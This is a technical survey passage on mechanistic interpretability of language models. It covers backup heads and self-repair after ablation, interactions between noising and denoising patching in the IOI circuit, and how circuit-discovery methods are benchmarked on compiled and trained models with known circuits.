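Scoring components separately, by patching or gradients, works best when each component's effect depends little on what the rest of the model is doing. Wang and colleagues found an early exception in the IOI circuit. When they ablated the three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) together, other heads supplied the right name instead. They then measured each remaining head's direct effect on the logit difference and labelled eight of these heads backup name movers.

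These eight heads don't all behave alike. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble the name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and raises its score, while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

Wang and colleagues had to identify the heads that did the same job and remove them as a group before they could find the backup heads. A search that ablates one head at a time misses backup heads because removing a single head doesn't make them important.

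### Self-repair after ablation

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts that the model completes correctly, and measured each layer's importance for its most probable next token in two ways:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the token's logit, with all other layers unchanged.
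- The ablation effect is how far the logit falls when activations from other prompts replace the layer's output and later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would, although it should do at least as much because ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

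Compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Most of the compensation at that depth came from MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's score and did so less after the ablation. Hardly any came from other attention layers.

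Removing a component may reduce performance only slightly even if no other component takes over. Suppose one component raises a logit by 1, and a later component responds by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the first component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The drop is 0.7 smaller than the first component's contribution, which looks like repair, but the later component has only stopped lowering the logit.

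In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single attention heads on general text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, particularly in later layers. It varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes ablation raised the logit above its original value.

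Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although that model has no attention or MLP layer after them. The cause is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains:

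change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect,

where S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the loss has disappeared because of a 2% change in scale.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they caution against reading the figure as precise. The rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with resampled values, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. Zeroing another head could raise the correct token's logit even when that head had been helping to raise it.

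Individual MLP neurons contributed too, often by reducing a negative effect. In over 40% of the cases tested in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head restored at least 10% of that head's direct effect, although its layer has 11,008 neurons. But the compensating neurons changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most for a particular head on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

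Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain backup heads. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would encourage it to develop spare capacity. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers refine the same prediction. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the first to do it may also signal that the task is finished. Without that head, the signal would be missing, so a later head could do the task instead.

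Two findings support this explanation. The backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and they began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, previous-token and induction heads did not seem to be repaired, so the explanation probably doesn't apply to every kind of head.

When other components only partly repair the loss of an important component, its effect usually remains detectable. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if a component raises a logit by X and others restore 0.7X, the remaining effect of 0.3X is often still large. The main risk is missing components near the threshold. With τ = 0.05, a component with an effect of 0.15 would pass, but 70% repair reduces the measured effect to 0.045, so a search would discard it.

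### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation behind these experiments. In this theory, developed by the philosopher David Lewis, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so under this theory its breaking depends on neither rock.

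Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a model, it corresponds to the OR arrangement, where noising one component at a time finds neither.

Backup heads are closer to preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first but Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Mueller writes that ablation would find the first cause but not the second. This is true only if the backup is incomplete, because with a perfect backup the bottle would break either way and ablation would miss the first cause too. Researchers can find the original component and then look for its backups because the compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured is partial.

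Effects in neural networks are matters of degree, but Mueller argues that researchers turn them into yes-or-no decisions when they apply a threshold, so they can still miss a component because another one does similar work. He also argues that missing even a few components is a problem. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the missing components will not be a random sample, and the circuits will misrepresent how the model works.

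Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same result, their effects often add up, so each component has a measurable effect. Mueller explains what single-component searches could miss, but not how often they miss it.

A component can also be missed because it has little effect on the output, even though it strongly affects a second component that matters for the output. Mueller borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder.

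Mueller found components of this kind in Pythia-70M. A previous study had identified a learned feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but the study's circuit showed nothing feeding into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the metric and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

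### How far noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each head interacts with the rest of the model by subtracting the head's denoising effect from its noising effect. They used exact patching, so errors in gradient estimates could not affect the results. They also ranked the heads by each effect and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none.

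| Task and change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

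The rankings mostly agree when the prompts are very similar. On the IOI task, with the same model, swapping the names instead of introducing new ones nearly removes the disagreement. The lowest figures may overstate the disagreement, because larger models have more heads, and if most have almost no effect on a task, small differences can reorder those heads without changing which ones matter.

In GPT-2 small, however, some of the most important heads change places. The following effects are averages over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, in which the corrupted prompts have three unrelated names. A positive effect means the head helps the model prefer "Mary" to "John".

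| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
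| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest noising effect. Restoring it in the corrupted run has a large effect because no other head there has "Mary" to copy, but when it is corrupted in the clean run, other heads can still copy "Mary". Head 9.6 ranks second under denoising but 142nd under noising, where it appears harmful. Ranking the noising effects by absolute size would put it ninth, so a search that ignores the sign would keep the head but give the wrong impression of what it does.

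By contrast, heads 8.6, 5.5, 3.0 and 4.11 matter almost entirely through interaction. They help the name movers avoid copying "John". Restoring one of them in a prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie doesn't help the model choose "Mary", probably because the name movers there have neither "Mary" nor "John" to copy.

If a researcher keeps the 26 heads with the highest scores, the same number as in the hand-traced circuit, neither noising nor denoising recovers the whole mechanism. Noising selects all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads but misses name mover 9.6. Denoising selects all three name movers but only one of those nine heads. The corrupted prompt also matters, since with swapped names even noising would leave out all four induction heads.

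These averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than its average.

### When interactions are large

Prompt similarity matters because interaction depends on how far the component and its bypass both move. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the residual stream, which describes how the metric curves. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

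interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the average of H over the region between the four runs. In words, a component and its bypass interact when the change in one alters how sensitive the metric is to the other. The upper bound on the interaction, which multiplies the sizes of the two changes by the greatest curvature, follows from this formula.

An example with a single number z in the residual stream makes this easier to check. Let the metric be 4z − z²/2, which has a second derivative of −1 everywhere. On the corrupted prompt z is 0, and on the clean prompt the component adds 2 and the bypass adds 1. The four runs give:

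| | Component corrupted | Component clean |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass corrupted | 0 | 6 |
| Bypass clean | 3.5 | 7.5 |

The denoising effect is 6 and the noising effect is 7.5 − 3.5 = 4, so the interaction is −2. The formula also gives 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2. Halving the component's change would halve the interaction, and halving both changes would reduce it to a quarter.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this on six heads from the IOI circuit by gradually moving each head's patched activation from its clean value to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. In models compiled from simple programs, the interaction was mostly zero.

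The bound helps explain when single scores are likely to mislead, but it isn't a convenient test because finding the largest curvature between the runs would be far harder than doing the four runs and calculating the interaction directly. A large bound also doesn't imply a large interaction, since the two changes may point in directions that don't affect each other.

### Why single scores don't predict the effect of a set

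Removing several components adds interactions among the removed components themselves. For two components,

effect of removing A and B = effect of removing A + effect of removing B + cross-interaction.

The cross-interaction is positive if the two components can partly replace each other, because removing both then does more damage than the separate effects suggest. It is negative if one depends on the other, because removing the first has already made the second less useful. (These signs are the reverse of those in the four-run comparison, where an AND arrangement gives a positive interaction.)

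On the Greater-Than task, ablating MLP layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating MLP layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This positive cross-interaction suggests that the layers partly compensate for each other.

The IOI circuit also contains many dependent pairs. The cross-interaction was negative in all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. It was strongest between heads 8.6 and 5.5, at −0.503. Their separate noising effects add up to a loss of about 2.30, but noising both together causes a loss of only about 1.79.

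Larger sets have a cross-interaction for every pair, every group of three, and so on. A circuit with 26 heads has 67,108,837 such terms. Researchers can measure the effect of removing the whole set in one patched run per prompt, but the 26 individual scores don't determine that effect.

An extreme case appears when one compares ablating the IOI circuit with ablating every head in the model:

| Heads ablated | Average fall in logit difference |
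|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the circuit and the other heads acted independently, removing both would lower the logit difference by 6.19. Instead, removing both lowers it by less than removing the circuit alone, as it did in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is removed, pushing the model towards the wrong name. Removing them as well therefore restores part of the lost difference.

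A faithfulness score is measured with the other heads removed and the circuit working, so it does not show what those heads do when the circuit fails.

### Which backup heads take over

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured each backup head's noising effect before and after corrupting all three name movers. If a head takes over from the name movers, its effect should grow when they are corrupted.

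| Head | Closest description | Effect with name movers intact | Effect without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 11.2 | Favours "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 |
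| 9.7 | Lowers the score of "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers hardly change when the name movers are removed, so they don't take over even though they do similar work. The largest increases are in heads 11.2 and 10.2, neither of which normally behaves like a name mover. The introduction to the same paper describes the backup heads as taking over, but its measurements support this for only some of them.

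This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues. Their 2% cut-off applied to a head's effect after the knockout, not to the increase in that effect, so a head that was already contributing could qualify. They also measured direct effects and replaced activations with averages, whereas the figures above include effects through later components and come from replacing activations with those from other prompts.

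Head 10.7, a negative name mover, changes more than most of the backup heads when the name movers are removed. Its effect goes from −1.249 in the intact model to +0.27. Its usual suppression of "Mary" therefore depends on the name movers being active, and losing that suppression can partly offset their removal.

### Searching for groups

Testing every combination of components would find all these relationships, but this is possible only for the smallest sets. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Its 32,491 connections form about 528 million pairs.

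Mueller suggests greedy searches as a compromise. Backups of known components are easier to find, since a researcher can remove the known components and repeat the search. Once three name movers are removed, testing the other heads takes only 141 more patched runs per prompt pair. Redundant components that mask each other from the start are harder to find, because the first search doesn't show which components to remove. More varied prompts can sometimes distinguish them. If one component responds to geographical terms and another to political ones, they may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions about countries but not on a wider set.

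### Combining noising and denoising

Running both kinds of patching takes far less computation than testing groups. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use it to sort connections into three kinds of gate. AND gates need all their inputs and OR gates need only one. In ADDER gates, each input contributes separately. They run a search with noising and another with denoising, then compare the circuits:

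- A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate.
- A connection found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate.
- A connection found by both belongs to an ADDER gate.

The researchers applied the combined search to GPT-2 small with three existing methods, ACDC, EAP and edge pruning. To see how complete a circuit was, they removed it from the model and measured how badly the rest performed. For circuits with the same number of connections, removing one found by the combined search damaged performance more than removing one found by noising alone. This suggests that the combined search missed fewer alternative routes.

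The gates also matched what Wang and colleagues had found. On the IOI task, OR gates almost always received connections from heads with the same function, while AND gates usually received them from heads with different functions.

However, the combined circuits were no more faithful than those from noising alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. This is unsurprising, because a circuit can reproduce the model's behavior with only one of two redundant routes. The second route matters for explaining what happens when the first fails.

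The classification also depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising circuit and be misclassified as AND connections. Chen and colleagues give both circuits about the same number of connections, which reduced the errors they measured but may not match the model's true proportions. Some relationships don't fit the scheme. The negative name movers do more harm when the S-inhibition heads are active, which is neither redundancy nor joint support for the right answer. When either of two pairs of components is enough to produce the behavior, noising and denoising components one at a time misses all four.

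### Reporting interaction as a result

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating interaction as information about the model rather than an error to remove. Epidemiologists already do this. In one study, alcohol was associated with a higher risk of a stomach infection in younger people and a lower risk in older people, so a single average effect would have hidden the main finding.

Running both noising and denoising on single heads takes little extra work. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so this requires 288 patched runs and two ordinary runs per prompt pair. A researcher can then report both effects and their difference, which would show that head 9.9 matters less when other heads have clean inputs and that head 5.5 matters only then.

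A head's interaction with everything else doesn't identify which components are responsible, though. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 all have negative interactions, as expected of redundant heads, but the group test showed that they don't compensate for the name movers. The IOI circuit is also unusually easy to interpret because earlier work had sorted its heads into groups by role. In a less familiar circuit, interaction scores can help researchers choose which heads to test together, but establishing that one head backs up another still requires removing both.

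## Tests against circuits known in advance

Nobody knows for certain which connections GPT-2 small uses for a task, so researchers can't directly check whether a search has found the right ones. But they can build a model whose circuit they know and run the search on it. They can also compare methods using an agreed set of tasks and scoring rules.

### True and false positives

If researchers know the circuit, they can sort every connection into one of two groups, inside or outside it. For a search that keeps some of the connections,

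true positive rate = circuit connections kept / all circuit connections

false positive rate = other connections kept / all other connections.

Suppose a model has 20 connections, 5 of them in the circuit, and a search keeps 6, of which 4 are correct. Its true positive rate is 4/5 = 0.8 and its false positive rate is 2/15, or about 0.13. Lowering the threshold usually raises both rates. The AUC in Conmy and colleagues' comparison is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it.

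A method can have a good AUC and still make many errors in a large graph. In GPT-2 small, a false positive rate of 1% means about 320 wrong connections, more than the 262 in the reference circuit for the Greater-Than task.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Select-aggregate operations move information between positions, as an attention head does. For each position, they select positions by a rule and average the values there. If the values are 10, 20 and 30 and the rule selects the first two positions, the result is 15.

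One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx" it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program as follows:

1. It draws the program as a graph of operations and lists the values each operation can produce.
2. It translates each operation into an MLP layer or attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
3. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
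4. It reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable and writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled model for this program has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP layer. Its residual stream has 14 numbers, of which 12 hold the input, one marks whether the token is "x" and one holds the fraction. The first MLP layer marks each "x", and the attention head in the second layer averages the marks. The other head and the other MLP layer do nothing. Anyone can read the circuit from the program, so a search result that includes either idle part is wrong.

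### The X-Proportion case

This model, X-Proportion, is one of the two compiled models on which ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP fell short when Conmy and colleagues used corrupted activations. Miller and colleagues traced the failure to the reference circuit.

The disputed connection runs from the input to the working attention head. The head uses it only for the position of each token, which determines which marks the head averages. A corrupted prompt contains different letters, but the token positions are the same, so replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt changes nothing the head uses. Replacing it with zeros erases the positions, so the head can no longer select which marks to average.

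If the head counts as having a single input, there are six possible connections between the parts that matter.

| Connection | Needed when replaced with zeros | Needed when replaced with corrupted activations |
|---|---|---|
| Input → MLP layer | yes | yes |
| MLP layer → head | yes | yes |
| Head → output | yes | yes |
| Input → head | yes | no |
| Input → output | no | no |
| MLP layer → output | no | no |

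A search that uses corrupted activations finds an effect for the first three connections and none for the other three. The reference circuit contained the four connections in the middle column, so the search can reach a true positive rate of at most 3/4 without false positives. To include the fourth connection, it would have to lower its threshold to zero, which would also include the two useless ones. If such ties count against the search, its AUC is 0.75. Its AUC is 1 when measured against the three connections in the last column.

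When Miller and colleagues used the reference circuit that matched the replacement values, all three methods recovered it perfectly on both compiled models. They had also changed Subnetwork Probing and HISP to score connections instead of whole components. The original versions kept every connection between two important components, even if it did nothing. ACDC needed no such change, so the mismatch with the reference circuit is enough to explain its poor result.

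Neither reference circuit is wrong. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice between them depends on whether the task includes working out token positions, which the prompts alone don't determine. Even with a complete listing of the program, which circuit is correct depends on the choice of replacement values.

### Trained models with known circuits

Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and activations, and no two of their variables share a direction in the residual stream. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore trained new transformers to implement known circuits. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

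They started from interchange intervention training, which assigns each step of the program to a component of the network. During training, researchers swap a step's value in the program and the assigned component's activation in the network between two inputs. They then adjust the weights until the network's output matches the program's.

The training never intervenes on components with no assigned step, so these components can still affect the output. Suppose one component should compute 3x + 2, and the network has two spare components. If one spare adds x to the output and the other subtracts x, they cancel and the network passes every test. But patching only the first spare with its value from x = 4, during a run on x = 1, raises the output by 3. A search would therefore be right to report that spare, even though the supposed circuit leaves it out.

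To keep the spare components from affecting the output, Gupta and colleagues swapped them too during training and penalised any change in the output. They trained the 16 models in their main comparison until, on validation data, swapping assigned components always gave the program's answer and swapping spare components never changed the output. The trained models' weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained model.

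Components outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, since swapping a constant between inputs has no effect. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their means, only components in the circuit mattered, but when they used zeros, some of the others mattered too. They note that this could mean the circuits are not entirely correct, or only that zero ablation is unreliable. As with X-Proportion, the known circuit is the right answer only for some replacement values.

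On these 16 models, ACDC had a significantly higher AUC than Subnetwork Probing, a difference that had been hard to establish on hand-traced circuits. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. ACDC also did better than a version of Subnetwork Probing that masks connections, and much better than plain EAP. It did not differ significantly from EAP with integrated gradients. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference.

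EAP may have done poorly because of how the models were made. Their gradients were very small, possibly because each model was trained until it made no errors. Small gradients would handicap any method that relies on gradients at a single point, however well it works on ordinary language models.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues designed their benchmark, MIB, mainly around ordinary language models. One track tests methods that locate circuits, and the other tests methods that locate a chosen concept within an activation. The circuit track has four tasks:

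- **IOI**, with the familiar two-name sentences.
- **Arithmetic**, with addition and subtraction of numbers of up to two digits.
- **Multiple-choice questions** about the colour of an object, where the prompt already states the answer.
- **ARC**, a set of school science questions in an easy and a challenge version.

The four language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth model is a small transformer trained to implement a known IOI circuit, as in InterpBench. It is the only model whose circuit is known in advance, so Mueller and colleagues score it by AUC. For the others they use CPR, which rewards task performance across circuit sizes, and CMD, which penalises any departure from the full model. Each original prompt has a fixed corrupted version. Final scores come from a private test set, which for IOI uses names and objects absent from the public data.

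To compare circuits made of components with circuits made of connections, they count a component as all of its outgoing connections. The table gives the AUC for the known circuit (higher is better) and the CMD for some of the others (lower is better). A dash means the method was not run, usually because it needed too much time or memory.

| Method | Known IOI circuit (AUC) | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Llama, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice | Llama, ARC challenge |
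|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – |
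| Gradient scores for whole components | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG with blended embeddings as the best method overall. Its lead over plain EAP is small on CMD, with an average of 0.068 versus 0.075 over the eleven combinations of language model and task. The lead is much clearer on CPR, with an average of 1.56 versus 0.93.

The replacement values also mattered here. Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit with activations from corrupted prompts. For GPT-2 small on IOI, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it also used these activations to find the circuit, but 0.29 when it used mean activations. They expected this difference because the first search more closely matches the test.

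The results for exact patching are more surprising, because it measures the effects that EAP only estimates. It did best on GPT-2 small but badly on Qwen. On the known circuit its AUC was 0.28, so it tended to rank connections outside the circuit above those inside. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts, since exact patching is slow, or that effects measured one connection at a time don't predict the effect of removing many together. But EAP also scores connections separately, so the second explanation can't account for the whole difference between the two methods.

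CMD also depends little on how well small circuits perform. It measures area along the share of connections kept, so circuits with up to 1% of the connections account for only 1% of the range. A method whose circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 1% and match the model perfectly from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.014, close to the best scores in the table. Yet Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with just 1–2% of a model's connections. Random selection scores almost exactly 0.75, which is also the score for circuits that recover nothing until they include the whole model, since the benchmark measures no size between 50% and 100%.

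### The 2025 shared task

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of a competition based on MIB, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports. They improved on existing methods in different ways:

- One team combined methods. Its best entry averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores.
- Another team changed how connections are selected. It resampled the training prompts and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. It then reserved part of the circuit for connections with positive scores and used an optimisation procedure instead of a greedy search.
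- Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, scored whole paths from input to output. Their search starts at the output and extends a path backwards only while its effect stays above a threshold.

All three teams reported results for the combinations below, except that the path method's multiple-choice scores come from Brunello and colleagues' own paper. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
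|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Combined methods | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Changed selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The combined method had the highest CPR in all three columns. Most existing methods already scored so low on CMD that there was little room to improve. The team that changed the selection step also submitted results for larger models. These mostly matched the earlier results, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama the team scored 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG. The organisers saw no clear winner, and they did not compare how much computation the methods needed. They left the leaderboard open, so newer entries may have overtaken these.

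Brunello and colleagues think their path search kept too few connections in Qwen, which has more layers than GPT-2 small and therefore far more paths. A method tuned on GPT-2 small may need a much wider search even in a model with half a billion parameters.

### Why known circuits are easier

Compiled models mostly lack the interactions that complicate searches in trained ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and the rest of the model in all 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, it was zero, to within 0.00001, for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

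This follows from how Tracr builds its models. Each variable has its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can therefore affect only the operations that use its output. Effects interact only when one of these operations combines that output with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts. Otherwise the effects add up. A method that scores connections one at a time can do well on such a model and still miss backup heads in GPT-2 small.

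Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the compiled programs, not the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained to imitate them. Those networks may have more interaction, but they were trained to give the program's answer after a swap, so they probably share much of the program's simplicity. Each network also performs a single task, while a language model uses the same components for many.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge these limits but defend the collection as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models will not work on advanced ones. The results so far don't fully support this. Plain EAP did poorly on their models, perhaps because of the tiny gradients, but did well on several language models in MIB. Exact patching ranked the connections of the known IOI circuit worse than chance but produced some of the best circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small. When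 a method fails on an artificial model, it is therefore worth checking whether the model caused the failure.

### Hand-traced circuits as the answer

The alternative is to use a circuit that people have traced in a trained model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the IOI circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, because Wang and colleagues removed both single heads and groups of heads and worked out what each group does. Gupta and colleagues reject such circuits as ground truth because they don't fully reproduce the model's behaviour and so may not be what the model uses.

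Brunello and colleagues' results show how hard it is to interpret agreement with a hand-traced circuit. Using a version of their method that removes paths outright, they recovered 97.5% of the components in the IOI circuit but only 47.6% of its connections. They attribute the gap to the large number of possible connections. The reference circuit may also include unnecessary connections, as Conmy and colleagues suspected of such circuits in general. Brunello and colleagues report no false positive rate, so their figures don't show how many connections outside the reference circuit the search kept.

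Differences in experimental setup add to the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing activations with averages, while most automated searches replace them with activations from a single corrupted prompt. Miller and colleagues warn that measuring overlap can be misleading in such cases. They could resolve the disagreement in the X-Proportion model by reading the program, but GPT-2 small has no such program.

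## Whether repeating the search gives the same circuit

Although researchers have no known program to check a GPT-2 small circuit against, they can repeat an experiment with one thing changed and compare the results. Miller and colleagues did this with the test that Wang and colleagues used to score their IOI circuit. Others have repeated the search itself with new prompts, different wording or different settings. The results often change considerably, and researchers disagree about what the changes mean.

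### Six choices in one test

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit by ablation.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | layers, heads and MLP layers, neurons, learned features | heads |
| What to cut | components, connections, whole paths | components |
| What to write in | zero, an average, noise, another prompt's activation | average |
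| Token positions | all together, or each separately | each separately |
| Direction | noising or denoising | noising |
| Where to intervene | inside the circuit or everywhere else | everywhere else |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The last two choices determine what counts as success. In a clean run, corrupting the circuit should destroy performance, and corrupting everything else should leave it intact. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring performance back, and restoring everything else should not.

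Researchers can compare a circuit with the full model by restoring the circuit's components in a corrupted run or by corrupting every connection outside the circuit. The second test is stricter because it confines clean information to the circuit, whereas restored components can also send it along connections outside the circuit.

### The IOI circuit under other settings

With the settings in the table, the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Cutting connections instead of whole heads raised this percentage substantially. When Miller and colleagues cut connections and also kept token positions separate, the median was well above 100%. That setting is the closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, since they described their circuit as connections between heads at particular positions.

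Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Treating all token positions together also lowered the score. Some combinations of settings gave results below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the repeated name. Miller and colleagues think such scores would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in their circuit and might have led them to choose different connections.

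The circuit also scored consistently higher on BABA prompts, which introduce the repeated name first, than on ABBA prompts, which introduce it second. The standard example starts with "When John and Mary" and is BABA. Starting it with "When Mary and John" makes it ABBA.

The score also depends on whether percentages are calculated before or after averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated a percentage. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 89%. The percentages for the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

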